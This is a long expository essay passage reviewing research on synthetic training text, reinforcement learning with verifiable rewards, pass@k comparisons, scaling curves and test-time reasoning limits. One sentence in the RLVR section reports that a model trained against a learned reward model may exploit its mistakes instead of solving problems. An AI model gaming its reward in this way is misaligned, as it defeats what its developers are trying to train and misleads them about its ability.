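Most synthetic text used in pretraining is not verified by a checker, and several studies have examined what it contributes. Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 small models, and Niklaus and colleagues generated over a trillion tokens for a similar study. *BeyondWeb* (2025) presents DatologyAI's own method. Smaller comparisons appear in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which did not rely on distillation, and in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which tested the synthetic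 text in a short stage after the main pretraining.

| Study | Size of the models trained | Synthetic share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | up to 3 billion parameters | about 30% was best | with a third, the same loss after 5 to 10 times less training, at large data budgets |
| Niklaus and colleagues | mostly 1.2 billion | 60–80% was best | benchmark average of 16.8, against 13.8 for web text |
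| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion | 40%, fixed | average accuracy of 63.7%, against 56.6% for web text |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 3 and 6 billion | about 12.5% and 25% were best | a mixture beat real text alone |
| *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* | 8 billion | none, mixed or all | averages of 0.440, 0.439 and 0.441 |

The best shares differ partly because the studies measure different things. Kang and colleagues measured how well the models predict varied human text. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks. Many of these consist of questions and answers, as does much of their rewritten text, and they acknowledge that some of the gain may come from this resemblance. Pages rewritten as tables raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 9.25 to 7.66. In the 6-billion-parameter runs, 25% was also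 the largest share tested, so the best share could be higher.

The 7.1-point gain in *BeyondWeb* probably overstates what rewriting can do. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, rewrote carefully selected pages but compared the result with web text that had hardly been filtered. Its lead over the strongest rival synthetic dataset was 2.6 points.

Models trained only on synthetic text usually do worse than models trained on a mixture of synthetic and web text. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, a model trained only on rewritten tutorials scored 12.3, and one trained on half tutorials and half web text scored 14.3. For maths problems the difference was negligible. Kang and colleagues found that textbook-style text alone was clearly worse than web text, and said this fits the predictions of model collapse.

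*It's All Training* (2026) disagrees. It describes SYNTH, a fully synthetic corpus generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, and reports that a 600-million-parameter model trained on web data trails the SYNTH version by double digits, even after post-training. But when Niklaus and colleagues compared eight datasets, SYNTH beat only one, a set of low-quality web text. The two studies used different tests, so both results could be correct, but neither shows that a model can do without human text.

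Beyond a certain size, larger generators hardly help. Kang and colleagues got better training text from a model with 8 billion parameters than from one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one. Niklaus and colleagues found that about 1 billion parameters was enough for most rewriting. The benefit of rewriting seems to come mostly from presenting the human author's facts in a more useful form. If it came mainly from knowledge the generator added, larger generators should do better, because they contain more of it.

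When models are trained on text that other models wrote, variety in that text matters more than neatness. Of 10,000 maths problems written by a Qwen 3 model, 7,619 began in exactly the same way. SmolLM2, another small model, was worse at following instructions, and only 68% of the outputs checked had a complete solution, but models trained on its text were better than those trained on the Qwen model's.

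Rewriting also makes poor pages usable. In one test, a model trained half on good web pages and half on rewritten bad ones scored 13.0, while a model trained only on good pages scored 11.8. Using rewritten pages delays the date when training text runs out. Reaching the same loss sooner also saves training time, but none of these experiments shows a model using rewritten text to learn something people didn't already know.

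### Where the checkers run out

The case for the technique is strongest in mathematics and programming, where a program can reject wrong answers independently of the model. Each round of checked attempts can then add information the model didn't have, but this isn't guaranteed. In the maths experiments in *Spend Wisely* (2025), models trained on a fixed amount of filtered data each round improved at first and then got worse. Models trained on an amount that grew each round improved more steadily, with some decline after very long training.

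A biased filter can also do harm. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses a simple statistical model and finds that the gains depend on how biased and how selective the verifier is. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) warns that methods for selecting synthetic data often assume that the person selecting can see the whole target distribution, and that someone who sees only part of it will make biased selections. Over many rounds of such filtering, the model learns to produce whatever the filter accepts.

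No program can tell whether an essay, a business strategy or a choice of research problem is good. Another model can judge instead, but it has usually read much the same text and may miss the same mistakes. A stronger model isn't necessarily a better judge. When Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 summarise news articles, selection by the newer Llama-3 produced worse results than Llama-2's own selection. Gwern suggests combining several different judges, which helps only with the mistakes they don't share. People can also rate the results, but they are slow and expensive, and they can't reliably rate work that is beyond their ability. Trying a strategy or a research programme in practice eventually shows whether it was good, but this may take years and tests only one attempt at a time, whereas a model can make thousands of attempts at a maths problem in an afternoon.

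## Does reinforcement learning teach new abilities or bring out old ones?

A checker can reject wrong answers, and reinforcement learning is the main way developers use its results to improve a model. The optimists' second premise is that this training keeps adding ability as developers spend more on it. Critics suspect that it only helps a model find answers more quickly that the base model could already reach. If so, reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond the limits of its base model.

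### From imitation to checked answers

Post-training usually begins with imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the base model learns to predict those responses token by token, as in pretraining.

Next, the model learns from human preferences. An earlier article by Raschka, *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, describes the method used for the first ChatGPT. The model writes several responses to the same prompt and people rank them, which is probably easier than writing a good response. The developer then copies the model, replaces the copy's last layer so that it outputs a single score instead of a next token, and trains it to predict the rankings. This copy, called the reward model, scores new responses, and reinforcement learning makes the original model more likely to produce high-scoring ones. The aim is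 to produce answers that people prefer, which aren't necessarily more intelligent.

The usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It compares the reward for each response with an expected reward, and it limits how far one update can shift the probability of a token, for example to 20% in either direction. Another network, the critic, estimates the expected reward and is typically as large as the language model. A developer who uses PPO therefore has to run four models: the one in training, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model and the critic.

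RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that checks each attempt and returns a reward of 1 or 0. The program takes less computation than a reward model and is harder to cheat. The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when it trained its first reasoning model, because in large-scale training a model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of solving the problem.

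### Scoring attempts against each other

DeepSeek had already found a way to drop the critic as well. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem and the group's average reward serves as the expected reward. The score of attempt *i*, called its advantage, is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the attempt's reward and std(r) is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one scores about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the tokens of the two correct attempts more likely and those of the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these scores.

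| Correct attempts out of 8 | Score of a correct attempt | Score of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The rarer a success is within its group, the more strongly the algorithm reinforces it. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so training makes good steps in failed attempts less likely and mistakes in successful attempts more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, explains that developers often use far more attempts per prompt with GRPO than with PPO because a score depends entirely on how an attempt compares with others in its group.

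If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is why RLVR needs a strong base model. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but at a 1% success rate the chance is only 8%. Developers can use larger groups of attempts or start with easier problems, but some attempts still have to succeed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a well-chosen order of problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

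Even a model that starts to improve through reinforcement learning can stall. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025), accuracy became hard to improve after several hundred training steps. The researchers suspected that their base models, which had at most 32 billion parameters, weren't good enough at exploring.

### What DeepSeek showed

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was the first open demonstration that RLVR could produce a reasoning model. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without the imitation stage. It applied GRPO directly to its 671-billion-parameter V3 base model, rewarding correct answers and the use of a fixed format that separated the reasoning from the answer.

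*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths contest for high-school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the researchers took the model's most common answer from many attempts at each question. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computation used in pretraining.

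R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To train R1, DeepSeek alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning, and R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 71.5%, compared with 59.1% for DeepSeek-V3, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Nature* published the work that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

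The training raised the success rate from 15.6% to 71.0%, but this doesn't show whether the base model was unable to solve the additional problems or solved them only rarely. Finding out requires giving the base model more attempts.

### The base model with a thousand attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, a measure that counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

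Pass@1 and pass@100 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves seven of them in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other three. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 63%, but pass@100 falls from 99% to 70%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in nearly everything they tested. They compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama with 8 billion) to versions trained with RLVR. The tests covered six sets of maths problems, three of programming problems and two of maths problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt or a few, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, one of the maths sets, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version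 when both had 128 attempts. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 kept falling.

One objection is that a model with enough attempts will get some answers right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had solved 25 such problems and had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them. On the AIME, it had sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where it is practically impossible to guess a program that passes all its tests.

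Luck therefore doesn't explain the whole result, but the hand checks covered few problems and looked for only one sound solution to each. Other researchers have since found that counting only attempts with correct reasoning can change how base and trained models compare.

The finding that training made some problems harder to solve is better supported than the claim that it taught no new reasoning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues point out in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) that, for any single problem, pass@k rises whenever pass@1 does. The curves can therefore cross only if the trained model has become worse at some of the problems. The evidence that it learned no new reasoning includes a test on just two AIME problems, in which the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions.

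Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It beat its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. A model of that size can therefore have abilities that its base model lacks, but the reinforcement learning in these experiments did not produce them.

### Longer training and rarer successes

The models in these experiments are small and now old, and Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change the result. ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA study by Liu and colleagues, reported that it does. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU-hours, and found solutions that the base model never produced. But their published curves stop at 256 attempts, and a solution that the base model finds once in 10,000 attempts would usually look new in such a test.

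Cheng and colleagues got both results from the same model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 maths problems for 200 steps. On the 2024 AIME, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On BoxNet, a task the training didn't cover and the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On one set of programming problems, pass@1024 moved in opposite directions depending on whether the researchers trained the model on maths alone or added 5,000 programming problems.

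They explain this with a model in which each attempt consists of choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Pass@1024 depends mostly on problems that the base model solves about once in 1,024 attempts. Training can move such a problem into or out of reach by making the right strategy slightly more or less common, which doesn't require a strategy the base model lacked. A change in pass@k in either direction therefore can't prove whether a model has learned something new.

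Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods the two models used. They collected 16 responses from each model to each of 240 questions and had a language model sort the responses by method. The trained model used fewer methods per question, an average of 2.66 against the base model's 3.24. But 12.7% of its responses used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 base model responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a much faster binary search. However, 16 responses are too few to show that a method is new, because a method the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in them.

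Chess avoids much of this difficulty because each position has a limited number of legal moves, and researchers can estimate the probability a model gives to each. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduced the whole training process at small scale. Their models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, learned from records of human games, then imitated synthetic lines of analysis, and finally practised on puzzles, with a reward for fully correct solutions.

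On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves, more often as the puzzles got harder. This explains why the larger models improved steadily at pass@1 but hardly at all at pass@16. A move the model already made a few per cent of the time isn't new to it, so even the cases that look most like new abilities fit the view that training makes rare successes common.

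Other work suggests that new abilities can come from combining old ones. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yuan and others in which reinforcement learning combined skills from pretraining into new ones, and another in which models suddenly mastered some problems and failed completely at others. Byrnes, who thinks models get most of their ability from imitation, would not call such combinations new, because the base model could already take each step some of the time. But by that standard, much of human mathematics would not be new either, since a person who learns to prove a theorem also combines familiar steps.

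Whether the limit is fixed matters more for superintelligence. It would rise if each round of training let the model solve harder problems, as in the loop Gwern described. The BoxNet result is a small example, since practice on maths made a different and rarely solved task easier. How far a developer could get from the base model would then depend on how much each round helps with the next. None of these studies ran enough rounds to measure that.

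### One bit per attempt

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from RLVR. Byrnes points out that it gives a model far less information than pretraining does. A pass-or-fail verdict on an attempt carries at most one bit, however many tokens the model wrote. If the model succeeds with probability p, the verdict carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.81 bits at 25% and 0.08 bits at 1%, so the model gets very little information per attempt from the hardest problems.

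Cheng and colleagues trained a model for 200 steps, each using 512 problems with 16 attempts per problem, for about 1.6 million attempts in all. The verdicts on those attempts contained at most 205 kilobytes of information, less than a typical phone photo, yet the model got better at maths.

Byrnes's critics replied that these few bits are more useful than most bits in human text. The number of bits in a verdict also doesn't limit how much of the model's behaviour can change. One bit can raise the probability of thousands of tokens, because the model has already written them and the checker only has to approve them. Ten bits are enough to pick out one of a thousand approaches the model already tries, but far too few to describe a complicated approach it has never tried. The information argument therefore supports the view that RLVR selects from what a model can already do, but it doesn't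 rule out large gains, because a long run makes many such selections, each starting from the result of the last.

### S-curves and straight lines

When Patel told Amodei in February 2026 that there was no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning, researchers at Meta and several universities had already published one. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on training runs and fitted this curve to the results:

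R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the computation used for reinforcement learning, and R is the average success rate on held-out problems. R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening.

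For their best recipe, B was about 2, which means that a run makes half its possible gain by C_mid, 80% by twice that much computation and 99% by ten times as much. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

In a comparison of several recipes on that model, the best had a ceiling of 61%. That limit is specific to the model, the recipe and the set of problems. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer was enough to raise the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer reasoning and larger batches also raised it. A much larger model had a far higher ceiling and overtook the small one with a sixth as much reinforcement learning.

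Amodei instead describes log-linear gains, and other studies have found such gains. In April 2026, Meta reported a log-linear trend in the training scores of its Muse Spark model, and Shen and colleagues fitted one to their chess models.

The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because the middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line when computation is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Cheng and colleagues fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two runs, and the two often fit almost equally well. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. The model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and programming levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. Both shapes worked better for maths than for programming and planning.

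In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) fitted a third kind of curve, in which each tenfold increase in computation cuts the share of failed problems by the same percentage. Their Qwen2.5 models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and results from the smaller ones predicted how efficiently the largest would learn. Larger models learned more from the same computation, but this advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. Reusing each problem up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, so a limited supply of checkable problems is less of an obstacle.

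Whether a trend looks straight also depends on how performance is measured. For *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained agents to play two video games and rated them with a version of Elo in which the agent with the higher game score wins. Each tenfold increase in computation added 241 points in one game and 224 in the other, enough for the stronger agent to win about four times in five. The average game score was much harder to predict. Unlike a success rate, which can't pass 100%, an Elo rating has no maximum. The best network size also didn't grow smoothly in one of the games, and the team argues that scaling laws don't exist for every environment.

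These results support a weaker version of Amodei's claim. With B at 2, the nearly straight part of the S-curve covers only about a fourfold increase in computation. If a company sees steady gains over several tenfold increases, its curves must be much shallower than the one Khatri and colleagues measured, or it must keep raising the ceiling with better base models, new problems and better recipes. Companies do change all of these between models. The steady gains may well continue, but a developer can't count on getting them just by training one base model for longer.

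Pretraining therefore still matters. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, a model's pretraining loss predicted its score after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. As the total computation budget for their 20-million-parameter chess model grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%, so even at the largest budget most of the computation went into learning from human games.

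## How far can longer reasoning and selection go, and at what cost?

Training improves every answer a model will later give. A developer can also spend more computation on a single answer, by having the model reason for longer or by choosing among many attempts. Gwern's loop depends on this, because one model's long searches become the next model's training data. But someone has to pay for the extra computation on each answer, and choosing among attempts helps only if there is a way to tell the good ones from the bad.

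### Why writing out the steps helps

A transformer does nearly the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the token is to predict. It performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, plus some that depend on how much text came before. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore performs about 140 billion operations to produce a one-token answer. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning first, it performs at least 10,000 times as many.

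The extra work also happens in sequence. Everything the model writes becomes part of its input, so each step can use the results of earlier ones. To multiply 47 by 86 without writing any steps, the network has to do the whole calculation in a single pass through its layers. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, only an addition remains. Writing out steps also lets the model try one approach, run into a contradiction and switch to another. Reasoning models get much better at this during reinforcement learning.

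### Choosing among many attempts

A model can make many separate attempts at a problem instead of one long one. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts contain at least one correct answer 63% of the time, and 500 attempts do so 99% of the time. But the user wants one answer, so the system still has to select one from the attempts.

Majority voting picks the most common answer. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time, a vote among 101 attempts will be right about 98% of the time. If it gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the vote will be wrong about 98% of the time, and adding more attempts will make an error more likely. The right answer can win with well under half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered, but voting fails whenever most attempts give the same wrong answer. Voting also can't pick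 the best of 100 essays, since no two will be the same.

Another method, best-of-n, uses a verifier to score every attempt and returns the highest-scoring one. The verifier has to be very accurate. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1% of incorrect ones. If 1% of attempts are correct, out of 10,000 attempts it will accept 100 correct answers and 99 incorrect ones, so an accepted answer is correct only about half the time. The table shows how often an accepted answer is correct for problems of different difficulty.

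| Share of attempts that are correct | Verifier passes 1% of wrong answers | Verifier passes 0.01% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

More attempts can't make up for a poor verifier, because they produce more wrong answers along with the right ones. A proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, but software tests miss some bugs, and a model that judges business plans probably makes far more mistakes than either.

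Tree search applies the verifier to unfinished attempts. The model proposes several next steps, the verifier scores them, and the program extends only the most promising. Byrnes gives the example of a problem with 20 steps, where the model gets each step right 10% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 10^20 tries. With a perfect judge of single steps, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 200 in all. But judging an unfinished solution is much harder than checking a finished one. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid but not that it brings the proof closer to completion. In Jones's experiments with Hex, the gains from more search leveled off unless the network guiding it improved.

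Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how many more problems the models of the time could solve with repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, an open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, at least one attempt passed the tests for 56% of the problems. The best system limited to one attempt solved 43% at the time. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% and cost $10.80 for the whole set, while one attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24% and cost $39. However, the benchmark supplied the tests used to identify correct attempts, and a programmer fixing a new bug often has to write them first.

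The results were very different on MATH, where the researchers had no automatic way to tell which answers were right. Llama-3-8B found the right answer at least once for 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and for 98.4% in 10,000. But when majority voting or a reward model had to choose an answer from those attempts, the best score rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

### Do small mistakes doom long chains?

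LeCun has used a simple calculation to argue that models writing one token at a time can't be reliable over long outputs. If every step has an independent chance e of going wrong, and one mistake ruins the answer, then n steps succeed with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of success is 37% for 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% for 10,000.

The formula is correct, but it applies only if the model never repairs a mistake. If the model notices and fixes 99% of its mistakes, the effective error rate falls to 0.001%, and 1,000 steps succeed 99% of the time. At 100,000 steps, the success rate is back to 37%. Fixing a constant share of mistakes therefore doesn't remove the limit, though at 99% it moves the limit a hundred times further away. How far a real model gets depends on how often it makes mistakes and what share of them it fixes, and neither number can be calculated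 from the formula.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published what looked like evidence of a hard limit. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty could be raised in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

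The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Long reasoning helped on medium-difficulty puzzles but not on easy ones, where models often found the solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

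*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that some of the puzzles were impossible. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the Apple team had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also argued that models were cutting long lists of moves short, and quoted output from one that gave the length of its answer as the reason for stopping. Several models did very well when asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

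The Apple team then dropped the River Crossing cases with six or more pairs and answered the other points in an appendix. On the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, the model typically made its first mistake around move 40, long before it could have run out of space. The team also objected that a program for such a famous puzzle is probably in the training data, so writing it reveals little about reasoning. That objection seems right for a test of reasoning, but if the question is whether a system can become superintelligent, it makes little sense to forbid it from writing a program when that is the sensible way to do the job.

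Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that it never had to write a long list. It still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, often moving disks back and forth in an endless loop of legal moves. In solvable versions of River Crossing, however, puzzles with longer solutions weren't necessarily harder. The model took 100 pairs across in a boat for four but struggled with only four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

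Later models show the same pattern. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. They report that accuracy is high on easy versions but drops abruptly as the puzzles get harder, often by more than 50%, and that longer reasoning doesn't reliably help. They argue that real reasoning would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop suggests that the models rely on brittle shortcuts.

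That inference doesn't hold for the Tower of Hanoi. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move is enough to cause an abrupt drop in accuracy.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 1% error per move | Success at 0.1% error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
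| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation. It used a version of the puzzle with ten disks, whose labels were shuffled so that a model couldn't recite a memorised solution, and the model had to give only the first c moves. As c increased, accuracy fell in the way one would expect if small random errors were accumulating. Such errors would also explain why the algorithm didn't help in Apple's experiments, since knowing the method doesn't prevent slips in carrying it out.

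But accumulated slips can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through about 100 moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi yet only about four of River Crossing, even in versions with a short solution. The Apple team suspects that River Crossing is rarer on the web. If so, this is an example of the uneven skill that Ruthenis describes, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's results suggest that a newer model had closed part of the gap.

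### A million moves without a mistake

If the errors are slips, checking every step should fix them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to single moves, whereas Brown's team had applied it to whole answers. With this method, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

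For each move, the program gives a fresh copy of the model the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The copy must return the next move and the resulting position. The program keeps asking new copies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then passes the position from that answer on to the next step. It also discards any response that is badly formatted or too long. Roughly one in ten responses longer than about 700 tokens contained an error, compared with one in a thousand short ones.

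If each copy is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to one alternative, the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). At an error rate of 1%, a single copy would almost certainly fail within the first thousand moves. Requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of getting through all million moves, and a lead of four gives 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need only slightly more checking per step than short ones. The team's model had an error rate far below 1%, so they used a lead of three, and the system finished without a mistake.

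This refutes the claim that errors must overwhelm any long chain of model output. The team of a million copies succeeded where Gemini's two-way dialogue failed because the votes were independent and each concerned one small question. But the method works only if the right answer at each step is more common than any particular wrong one. The researchers also supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. Working these out is most of the work in a research project, and if the model gets them wrong, most of the copies will vote for the same mistake.

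### How much of the gain comes from longer chains

A developer pays for training once, but computation spent on answers costs money every time someone uses the model. In an October 2025 essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the gains from each. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that he assumed it was built on. He estimated how much better the reasoning model would do if it wrote no more tokens than the older one, and credited that gain to training. He credited the rest to longer chains of thought, which were up to 30 times as long.

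| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer chains (points) | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These figures, from one pair of first-generation reasoning models, show that users of those models had to pay for most of the improvement again with every question. The split doesn't measure how much training matters, because, as Ord says, training taught the model to make good use of such long chains.

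Accuracy rises roughly logarithmically as models reason for longer. In OpenAI's announcement of o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised the model's accuracy on AIME problems from about 20% to about 80%, and Ord finds similar slopes for several other models and benchmarks. The climb is this slow partly because the problems in a benchmark vary widely in difficulty. If all the problems were equally hard, and a perfect verifier chose among independent attempts, going from 20% to 80% would take only about seven times as many attempts. In practice, some problems need thousands of times as much compute as others, so each tenfold increase lets the model solve another group of them.

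In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord points out that brute-force repeated sampling also produces an S-curve whose middle looks straight. OpenAI's chart therefore can't show how much better o1's reasoning is than repeated sampling, although Ord guesses that it is better.

### A millionfold more training

The same announcement showed o1's score rising during reinforcement learning, but 100 times as much computation raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. That slope is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training computation.

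Ord, like Byrnes, notes that a pass-or-fail verdict contains little information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he estimates that a long agent task may take a million tokens and yield at most one bit of information, whereas each token of human text yields about three bits even late in pretraining. He adds that partial credit could yield more.

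Ord assumes that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 requires 100 times as much pretraining or 1,000 times as much inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so it would need a millionfold increase. Early reasoning models used so little reinforcement learning that a tenfold increase barely affected the total cost of training. By July 2025, however, xAI presented Grok 4 as trained with about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord calculates that a millionfold increase from there would take a million data centres the size of xAI's, which had 200,000 chips. One training run would then use as much electricity as the world generates in five years.

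Nobody will build that, so if the slopes hold, reinforcement learning of the 2025 kind can't deliver another such jump just by growing. But this result depends heavily on its inputs. Jones's Hex results, which Ord cites, imply that 100 times as much training is worth about 225 times as much search, not 1,000. With that figure, reinforcement learning would have to grow about 50,000-fold, one-twentieth of the growth needed with the 1,000 figure.

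Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the slope itself, because OpenAI removed the numbers from its charts' horizontal axes and plotted few data points. Better methods can also change the slope considerably. In a comparison by Khatri's team, their improved recipe gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in computation, though the team used much less computation than OpenAI. Epoch AI also expects that companies have improved their practice tasks since o3, and that they had little reason to economize when this training was a small part of the budget.

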